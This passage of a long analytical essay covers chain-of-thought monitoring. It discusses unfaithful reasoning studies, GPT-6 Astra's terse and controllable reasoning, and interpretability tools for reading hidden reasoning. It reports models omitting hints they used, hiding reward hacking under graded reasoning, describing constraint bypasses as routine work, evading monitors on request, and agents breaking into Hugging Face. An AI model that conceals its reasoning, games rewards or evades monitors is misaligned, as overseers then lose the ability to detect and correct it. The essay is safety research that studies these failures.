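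Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For a group of more worrying hints, including one saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it for brevity. The models also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions.

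Anthropic then trained a version of Claude on difficult math and programming problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its chain of thought would also mention hints more often. Faithfulness at first rose by 63% relative to its starting value on one set of questions and by 41% on another, then leveled off at 28% and 20%, respectively.

In another experiment, the hints pointed to wrong answers and training rewarded the model for choosing them. The model learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. When it was asked which of four things raises the risk of cancer and the hint pointed to fish, it wrote a long argument that fish was the answer.

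Chua and Evans (2025) ran a similar test in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* and found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model that was not trained to reason. Reinforcement learning on answers thus seems to have made chains of thought more faithful, though still far from reliable. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they vary with the kind of cue and with the model that judges whether a text relies on it.

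These tests are also weak evidence about hard problems, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing out any reasoning. The argument from depth therefore never applied to them, as Anthropic acknowledged. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds the same division in research on cheating, where monitors can detect cheating that requires explicit reasoning, but models often don't mention simpler cheating.

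Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies of tasks that a model could do well only by writing out its reasoning. The researchers looked for prompts that would lead the model to hide what it was doing from a monitor and still succeed at the task. The models struggled to do both. This is good evidence for the argument from need, but the studies tested models from 2025, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model specifically to evade monitors would eventually work.

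### Right answers with broken derivations

Ordinary prose is hard to check automatically, so Puduppully and colleagues used artificial school problems in which a program knows every quantity and how it depends on the others. In one problem, the model has to work out how many organs the manatees in a salt marsh have in total. Each manatee has 18 of one organ, and the number of manatees in the marsh is 3 more than that, or 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh, which is 21 again. Every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, so the 21 + 18 = 39 organs in each manatee become 16, and the marsh total of 21 × 16 = 336 becomes 14.

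If a model adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the 18 organs, it still gets 39 and the right final answer. But adding animals to organs makes no sense, and the program that checks the derivations rejects the step.

Puduppully and colleagues trained small models, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, on valid derivations with up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, nearly all correct answers came with valid derivations. On problems with 23 operations, 58% of answers were correct, and 31.6% of those came with an invalid derivation. In just over half of the invalid derivations, a reader could find the errors only by comparing the derivation with the problem.

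Some of the correct answers may be luck, since the answer is always a whole number from 0 to 22 and a program that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. But luck doesn't make the derivations any more reliable. A reader who had checked many short problems, and found the written steps sound whenever the answer was right, would have been wrong to assume the same of longer ones. No reward had encouraged the model to conceal anything, so this kind of failure can arise without such pressure.

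Other models in the experiment learned from damaged texts. One group trained on derivations from different problems and still correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar length. But a model trained to give the answer with no derivation got 88% right, so the irrelevant text did not help.

A partly scrambled text was more useful. When the researchers shuffled the words of the first 30% of sentences, the model solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no derivation and 99% for the model trained on valid derivations. The later sentences were still in order, which may account for much of the benefit. No text from this model passed the check, so a chain of thought can help a model a great deal without being an argument that anybody could follow from start to finish.

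These models are tiny and never learned ordinary English, while large models tend much more strongly to write as people do. Puduppully and colleagues also measured whether the derivations were valid, not whether they were faithful. A model that wrote a nonsensical step, such as adding animals to organs, might have carried it out exactly as written.

### Why monitors succeed and fail

A monitor's success or failure doesn't establish whether a chain of thought is faithful, because monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two case studies.

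In one experiment, a DeepSeek model analysed programs for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models saw the program, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury chose the right label in 42% of 59 new cases. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right in 53% of them.

In C, a null character marks the end of a piece of text. According to one of the model's analyses, extra null characters inside the text would make a program measure it as too short, reserve too little memory for the copy, and write past the end of that memory. But the functions that copy the text stop at the same null character as the one that measures it, so the copy fits. The jury accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers did not.

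Li and colleagues also looked inside the network for a sign that it used the reasoning it wrote. Removing a pattern of activity associated with identifying a flaw changed the verdict in 15 of the 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed between 5 and 11. This is rather weak evidence that the text was faithful. Even so, the jury probably failed simply because it was poor at judging security arguments. A human expert given the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, but the jury hardly agreed with either the expert or the labels.

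In the other case study, a false statement that an expert endorsed a wrong option led the same model to choose that option in 112 of 398 questions. Seven attempts to find a small part of the network responsible for this effect failed, but a monitor given the question, the chain of thought and the correct answer correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced set. The monitor may not have needed the chain of thought, though, because the model's answer in this set was wrong whenever it had followed the expert and right whenever it hadn't. A rule that checked only whether the answer was correct would also have classified all 22 cases correctly.

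A fair test must therefore compare a monitor that reads the chain of thought with one that sees only the model's actions. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish this comparison along with measures of legibility, faithfulness and the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some of these measures but not all, and that the companies' tests differ too much for outsiders to compare the results easily.

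### Drift away from ordinary language

Some chains of thought are hard to read, whether or not they are faithful. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects examples. A mild one is the clipped style of recent Claude models, in which "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge. A more extreme one comes from an evaluation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 contained lines such as "Ear illusions" among stray quotation marks.

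At least some of these passages help the model perform, even though they may look like noise. Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment in which removing the illegible parts of a text made a model's performance considerably worse. They also cite DeepSeek's report on R1-Zero, an early model that was trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning and mixed English and Chinese. Penalising the mixture made the text easier to read but lowered the model's performance.

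Sullivan and Koller prove that training a model to imitate written solutions limits how far it can drift from human language, and that reinforcement learning on answers alone does not. Their explanation is that imitation ties the model to the language of the solutions, while reinforcement learning gives the same reward for a text in any language if the answer is right. The proof shows that unlimited drift is possible under reinforcement learning, but not that it is likely.

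They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that at the frontier of AI, monitorability "cannot be improved without harming performance". The theorem doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because of how they define drift. Their measure compares the probabilities that people and the model give to each combination of reasoning and answer, and it grows without limit as the model stops producing combinations that people produce. Suppose people get a certain question wrong half the time. A model that always answered it correctly, with a clear argument in plain English, would have infinite drift, because it would never give the wrong answers that people give.

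Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift, as they define it, can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if people usually reason wrongly about a problem, a model that wrote the same reasoning and then gave the right answer would have changed what the words mean. But the model could also write the sound argument that only a few people find. That would also count as drift under the theorem, even though it would make the text more useful to operators.

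Their experiment is better evidence than the theorem. They trained three small models on school mathematics, either by imitation of written solutions or by reinforcement learning, and had other models guess the final answer from the first part of each text without seeing the question. For two of the three, the answer was harder to guess from texts produced after reinforcement learning than from those produced after imitation. One of these, a Llama model, improved from about 8% of answers right to 23%. The third model, Qwen, could already answer about 61% of the questions before training, and its answers were almost equally easy to guess after either kind of training.

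This fits the hypothesis that models drift when reinforcement learning makes them discover something new, not when it only brings out what they could already do. Versions of the Llama model from separate training runs also had more trouble using each other's texts than versions trained by imitation did. If the same is true of large models, a copy trained on the same problems may not be a good interpreter. But the experiment used one set of problems and very small models as readers, and the texts it produced were far more readable than the worst passages from GPT-5.

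Developers have begun to translate chains of thought into plain language. Davies and Bearman mention that an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the original chains of thought. A translation makes the text legible again, but readers then have to trust the translator, much as Armstrong's operators had to trust the summary of a plan.

### Intentions and inferences

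Chains of thought have been most useful for finding out what a model is trying to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. According to Puduppully and colleagues, METR's investigators read the agents' chains of thought and reported that the agents had coordinated and had recruited one another for risky experiments. In its chain of thought, one agent considered giving up its own success for the good of the group. The investigators could hardly have learned as much from a list of the agents' commands. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its monitoring system would probably have caught the activity had the system been running, but this is the company's own judgment, which it didn't test.

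An intention is relatively easy to find in a chain of thought. It may appear many times in a long text, and a monitor needs to catch it only once. A monitor can also recognize "Let's hack" even if it couldn't have done the hacking itself. The steps of an inference are harder to judge. In the manatee problems and the security analyses, the texts made clear what the models were trying to work out, and the errors were in lines that didn't follow from earlier ones.

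The operators of a tool AI need to judge the inference as well, since a system with no bad intentions can still propose a disastrous plan. They can sometimes use the written argument without knowing whether it is faithful. Suppose a delivery plan includes the claims that the vaccine keeps for 12 hours outside a refrigerator and that the longest journey takes 9. An operator can look up the storage limit and time the journey. If both figures are right, the vaccine will survive the journey, however the system chose the route. The operator still won't know whether the system preferred that route because of a note about the buyer's favourite warehouse, and can't use the text to check for a danger that isn't in it.

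## Why are newer models writing down less of their reasoning?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often leaves them empty or nearly so. Readable reasoning had appeared as a by-product of making models more capable, but this still more capable model produces less of it. The decline would support the claim that highly capable systems have to be opaque if it comes with capability itself, but not if it comes from design and training decisions that developers could change.

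### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI compared the two models using the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025). In one test, a monitor has to work out whether a hint changed a model's answer. One monitor reads only the chain of thought, another sees only actions and final answers, and a third sees everything. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

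OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, reports that monitors did worse with Astra's chains of thought than with Sol's at most lengths. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse with Astra. Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra, partly because its final answers were more likely to mention the hint in some tests.

Most of the drop came from how little Astra writes. Guan and colleagues had found that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, and when OpenAI compared long texts of equal length, the gap between the two models mostly disappeared. It remained on two tests, one of which measures whether a patient's opinion sways the model's answers to health questions. The opinion did shift Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. Anthropic found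 the same kind of omission with planted hints in 2025.

Wording also made a small difference. On a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as routine work to organize the code into modules, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI did not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor is more likely to miss a workaround described this way.

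OpenAI also ran Astra with its chain of thought switched off. Astra could do far more this way than earlier models could, including tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number and so couldn't write its working in the answer either. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. The model has this ability even though OpenAI doesn't plan to offer the setting to customers.

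The other large change was in controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought. The tests pair an ordinary exam question with an instruction such as avoiding a certain word or using only lowercase letters. Low scores are reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. In March 2026 nearly all models failed these tests. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2, told not to use "XOR", used it several times, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then used it four more times.

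Six months later Astra was following such instructions most of the time. Longer texts are harder to control, so OpenAI compared texts of similar length. At lengths of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, Astra was asked which official had been known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The question only required remembering a name, so Astra didn't need to write out any reasoning to answer it.

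OpenAI also found that when testers told the models to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than Sol. But OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. That fits the argument from serial depth, since a model that has to write to solve a problem has to write something relevant, though fewer problems now require Astra to write at all.

### More computation between the words

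A standard transformer with 100 layers performs about 100 steps in a row before it writes a token. Recurrent depth raises that number without adding layers. The network sends its intermediate result, a list of numbers, from layer 100 back to layer 1 and runs all the layers again before it writes a token. Two passes give about 200 steps per token, so a calculation that needs 10,000 steps in a row would take at least 50 tokens instead of 100.

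A fixed number of passes raises the limit on how many serial steps a model can take without writing, but doesn't remove it. A plan that needs a million serial steps would still require the model to write 5,000 tokens. If the network could make unlimited passes, its depth would no longer require it to write anything. How much a model must write therefore depends on whether its design loops twice or a thousand times, and the word "recurrence" covers both.

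In latent reasoning, a model works through intermediate steps without writing them as tokens. In 2024 researchers at Meta tried this with a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Coconut uses the numbers from the model's top layer directly as the next input, instead of turning them into a token first. After a set number of these latent steps, the model goes back to writing. The researchers trained the model on written solutions, replacing the written steps with latent ones a few at a time.

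The results, from the small GPT-2, were mixed. The silent version got fewer answers right on school mathematics than the version that wrote its steps, but it did better on logic puzzles that required a search through many branching paths. The researchers' explanation was that one list of numbers can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. Much of a planner's work is searching through possibilities, so this advantage would be attractive in a tool AI.

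A list of numbers can also hold far more than a word. A list of 10,000 entries of 16 bits each can carry up to 160,000 bits from one round to the next, compared with about 17 for a written token. A network needn't use all that capacity, but people can't read what it does store there without interpretability methods. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* uses the popular name for this medium, "neuralese", and describes written language as the bottleneck that developers have long wanted to remove.

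Latent reasoning is inefficient to train, which has helped keep reasoning in words. A transformer training on existing text can process every token of a passage at once because the tokens are already known. Latent thoughts are not known in advance, so the network has to compute them one after another, which makes poor use of hardware built for parallel work.

Public information only partly shows how much of this applies to Astra. OpenAI's system card mentions architectural changes in its discussion of controllability but doesn't describe them, and the company says it is "quite confident" that they did not cause the rise in controllability. That leaves open whether the changes help Astra reason without writing its steps down. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* states as fact that OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can think for longer before each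 token of the chain of thought. Two days after the launch, TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) noted reports, not confirmed by OpenAI, that the company may have deliberately limited the visibility of the model's reasoning to improve its abilities.

Astra's performance worried people regardless of its design. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that Astra seemed to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". If rivals believed OpenAI had gained an advantage by giving up readable reasoning, they might give it up too. His reply doesn't contradict Greenblatt's observation, and OpenAI's own tests without a chain of thought broadly support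 it.

### OpenAI's study of the causes

On 10 November 2026, a group at OpenAI that included Pachocki published a study of the causes of this change. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines four influences: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models. As proxies for monitorability, the group measured controllability and what a model can do without a chain of thought.

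Researchers found that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict text. Its success is usually measured by perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a sample it had not seen. Log-perplexity is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities with the minus sign removed, so a lower number means better predictions.

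In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's Pachocki gave figures for several OpenAI models, measured on the company's own code. They were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Such figures are plausibly connected to whether a model writes out its reasoning. Textbooks and websites often print a problem and its answer without the working. A model that can calculate the answer in a single pass will predict the next token of such a text better than one that can't. Pretraining therefore rewards a network for doing as much reasoning as possible between one token and the next, even if nobody intended it to reason silently.

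The timing also fits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. In the flat period, most of the progress came from teaching models to reason at length in writing. People came to believe during those years that more capable models would write down more of their reasoning, which may have been truer then than it has been since. But Toby Ord, a philosopher who also studies AI progress, suspects that this pattern is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen text is small.

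Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. A design that makes more passes through its layers should do this, since it allows more steps before each token.

Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can also increase controllability. The finding about reinforcement learning is surprising. In Astra, controllability rose as reinforcement learning went on, whereas the March study had found that this kind of training cut controllability by more than a factor of ten in the openly available models it examined. OpenAI was still looking for the cause in September, and had noticed only that controllability rose along with the ability to act without written reasoning. For easy questions, the two may rise together only because a model that doesn't need its chain of thought to solve the problem can use it to follow the instruction.

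Training on other models' writing might raise controllability more directly. Developers now train on a lot of text that earlier models produced, and some of it discusses AI systems or consists of reasoning. A new model could learn from this text what a chain of thought looks like when it follows instructions, much as it learns any other style.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. They also call both proxies imperfect. A model that could solve a problem silently or disguise its reasoning may still write that reasoning out openly. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their chains of thought were not better at evading monitors in some of the tests. The forecast is therefore less certain than the measurements. Astra's short and empty chains of thought are more direct evidence than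 either proxy, because they already leave a monitor with little or nothing to read.

### What developers could have done otherwise

Of the influences in the study, pretraining is the most closely tied to capability. Nobody knows how to make a network much better at predicting text while keeping it unable to reason between tokens. Developers are unlikely to give up better prediction, because nearly all of a model's other abilities depend on it.

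A developer who wants a more capable model can run the same layers more times, which is called recurrent depth, or add layers, data or written reasoning. These options don't all have the same effect on what people can read. Recurrent depth and extra layers both raise the number of serial steps per token. Each extra layer needs its own parameters and memory, which discourages developers from adding very many, while repeating the same layers takes more computing time but hardly any more memory for parameters.

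The clearest choice developers make is whether to grade the chain of thought, which risks teaching the model to leave things out. Google measured this effect in a small training run separate from its production models, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card. Over the run, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test) increased by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the chain of thought rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the chain of thought, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

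This is only one small run, but the comparison is fairly direct evidence that the grading was the cause. After the training, the model hacked more even though its text looked cleaner. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra faced no significant pressure of this kind.

Pachocki thinks the rule against grading is becoming harder to keep. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) lists three reasons why chain-of-thought monitoring is weakening. Two resemble the study's proxies: models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them much smarter without any written reasoning. The third is that reasoning now mixes with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to say which text they should leave alone. A company could separate the two kinds of text more strictly, but an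 agent working with others may have to reason partly through its messages to them.

Comparisons between companies also suggest that capability isn't the whole explanation. In the March tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored 36.1% for controllability, while DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.1% and most of the others scored below 10%. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model. Models of similar ability can evidently differ a great deal, presumably because their developers trained them differently.

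Training can also push models to write down more of their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. Suppose a model recommends warehouse A half the time and warehouse B half the time. A chain of thought that lets a reader predict the choice with certainty supplies one bit of information, and one unrelated to the choice supplies none. The reward doesn't need labelled examples. It also doesn't need a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

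Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose chains of thought had already become less informative. One had learned to compress its text, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. All three became easier to monitor. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that nobody had degraded. Bakker and Anwar acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model has lost the ability to hide its reasoning selectively. A text that predicts the answer may also leave out why the answer is right, which is what the operator of a tool AI most needs to know.

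### What it costs to keep reasoning written

A developer can often get the same result from a large model that writes down little reasoning or a smaller model that writes down a lot. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that the smaller model is easier to monitor but can require more computing.

Suppose a large model has a trillion parameters and solves a planning problem in 500 tokens, while one with 100 billion parameters needs 8,000 tokens. If every parameter is used once for each token, the large model uses its parameters 500 trillion times and the small one 800 trillion times, so the small model's readable solution takes 60% more computation. It also gives a monitor sixteen times as much text to read, and even if the small model writes each token four times as fast, the user waits four times as long.

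A government considering a tax reform would gladly pay 60% more for an argument its economists could examine, because the extra expense is trivial for a single important plan. But for a company that answers millions of questions a day, that expense could determine whether the product makes a profit.

Customers also can't easily reward a company for readable reasoning, because they often don't see it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good and secondarily to stop competitors from training on it. The first reason makes sense given Google's experiment. But hiding the reasoning means that only the developer's staff and their monitors can inspect it, while an outside operator who has to decide on a plan gets an answer and an explanation written for display.

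A company that keeps written reasoning therefore bears the whole cost, while competitors that drop it can charge less or answer faster. Each company might prefer that they all keep reasoning readable, yet still do better by dropping it while the others keep it. The pressure to drop it is weaker if readable reasoning helps a developer find faults in its own models, which OpenAI says it does.

### Who should commit to what

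Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were listed first on the 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile. In an open letter on 8 October, the three asked OpenAI to keep its most advanced models monitorable, to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, and to let its researchers talk openly with other safety organisations (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). According to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, which relays a CNBC report, they also wanted the company to suspend the development of models that would be harder for people to monitor.

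The two sides disagree about the dismissals. Understanding AI reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the outside organisation investigating the Hugging Face attack, and that he described contact with METR as his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety groups. Wang says it told her she had accessed an executive's email, which she says she did by accident and reported within minutes. OpenAI replied on 9 October that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, that there had been a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising concerns. There is not enough public evidence to establish which account is correct.

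The disagreement about monitorability itself is narrower. In a reply quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI agreed that preserving it "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". This position is reasonable given the competitive pressure, because a company that restrained itself alone might lose customers to less readable models and change nothing. But a company can also use the need for a common commitment as a reason to wait for the others. OpenAI was asked to act first by suspending certain models.

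Pachocki had partly endorsed this in September. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, and said auditors, governments or international bodies should enforce shared safety standards. His strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly was that people will need them for defence, such as securing computer systems against other AIs.

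OpenAI also promised in Astra's system card not to accept a decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it did not specify the limit there. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that chain-of-thought monitoring works less well on this model than on GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Outsiders can't tell whether that broke the promise, because nobody has stated the limit.

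European rules offer some outside scrutiny. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. According to TNW, the report must cover evaluations, safety measures and the findings of external evaluators, and include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Officials can use this material to question a company's claims. As TNW describes it, though, the code only requires companies to report, so a company could comply by accurately reporting that people can no longer follow how its model reasons. It could also still supply the samples, because a model that doesn't write down its reasoning still has inputs and outputs.

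Pachocki later proposed a limit that outsiders could check. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that companies agree not to go beyond a certain level, defined by perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a stated milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The November study partly supports using perplexity, since lower perplexity is one of the things that let models reason without writing. However, a limit on perplexity alone would not address graded chains of thought, and companies that test on different texts would first have to agree on how to compare their results.

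## Can hidden reasoning be translated into human concepts?

If models write down less of their reasoning, people will have to look for it inside the network. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computation, is the most obvious candidate to replace chain-of-thought monitors. Researchers would have to recover the steps that led to an answer and, where those steps use concepts that no human has, teach those concepts to the operators. They have made progress on both tasks, though mostly with short inferences and board games.

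### Tracing one answer

When a language model completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised that the two cities go together. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does both at once.

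The individual units of an ordinary network are hard to read because each contributes to many unrelated computations. Some researchers avoid this by training sparse networks, but Lindsey and colleagues studied a network that had already been trained. They trained a second network, the replacement model, to imitate parts of the first using 30 million "features", few of which are active at any time. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, such as passages about Texas. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influence one another and the next token, and drew the results as an attribution graph, a diagram with arrows leading from the input to the answer. They then deleted the weakest arrows and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

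In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for "capital", activate features that make the model write "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skips the Texas features.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", it wrote something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model wrote "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer.

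The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly and doesn't explain how the original chooses which earlier words to draw on. A trained person can often spot the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting the tests.

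That is fast for research but slow for reading a long plan, because each graph explains a single token. At one to two hours each, the graphs for a plan of 1,000 tokens would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or six months to a year of full-time work. Operators could save most of this time by tracing only the important tokens, such as the number of vaccine doses, but they would have to know which ones those were. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model through their method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

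### Words the model is ready to use

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that needs much less compute. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that make a model ready to use a word, whether or not it goes on to write it. They calculated how tiny changes to the numbers at a given layer would affect what the model writes at that point and later. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts so that a word's score reflects a general readiness to use it, not a quirk of one context.

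If h is the list of numbers at some layer, the method calculates

scores = W × J × h,

leaving out some rescaling. J is a table of the average effects of that layer on the last one. W is the model's own table for turning the last layer into a score for every token. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for a table like J. Once they have calculated J for a layer, each reading takes hardly any computing.

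Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The reading in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that "spider" was an intermediate step and not just another representation of the answer.

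The longest chain they describe has two hidden steps. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the readings show 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths.

The lens captures a small part of the network's activity, but much of the reasoning seems to depend on that part. The researchers split a model's measured representation of a hidden concept into the part the lens could express and the remainder. The first part made up 10% to 15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and that fell to 6% when the researchers kept the remainder from acting through the words in the lens.

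In another experiment, they repeatedly removed the ten strongest lens directions over a range of layers. The model still did well on multiple-choice questions but failed almost all questions that required two steps. On school mathematics, it lost much less accuracy when it could write out its working, which is what we would expect if writing can replace hidden steps.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a global workspace, a small store of information that some neuroscientists believe many parts of the brain can use. Much useful computation happens outside these representations. A model that continues a passage with lines of fixed width has to keep track of how long each line is, but no numbers appear in the reading, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties doesn't move the line break. If someone asks how long the line is, numbers do appear, and the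 same replacement changes the model's answer. The model uses the count in both cases, so it can use a concept that is missing from the reading. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens might miss a harmful behaviour in the same way if training had made it routine.

Even a complete list of concepts would not show the reasoning that connects them. An operator who sees "truck", "delay" and "refrigerator" can't tell whether a late truck will spoil the vaccine or a broken refrigerator will hold up the truck. The lens also works only for concepts that fit in one token, although the researchers have begun to extend it to phrases. Some readings make no sense to anyone, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

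### Turning activations into sentences

Sentences can show how concepts are connected. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model. The first receives a list of the model's internal numbers, called an activation, and describes it in words. The second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

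The pair needed a start, because an untrained describer writes nonsense. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text that Claude had written. They measured the later progress as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations),

which is 0 for a system that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

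The descriptions have helped researchers explain unexpected model behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied, and before any obvious cue in the message. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

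The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched something the model used. Before writing the second line of a couplet, Opus 4.6 seemed to plan to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended.

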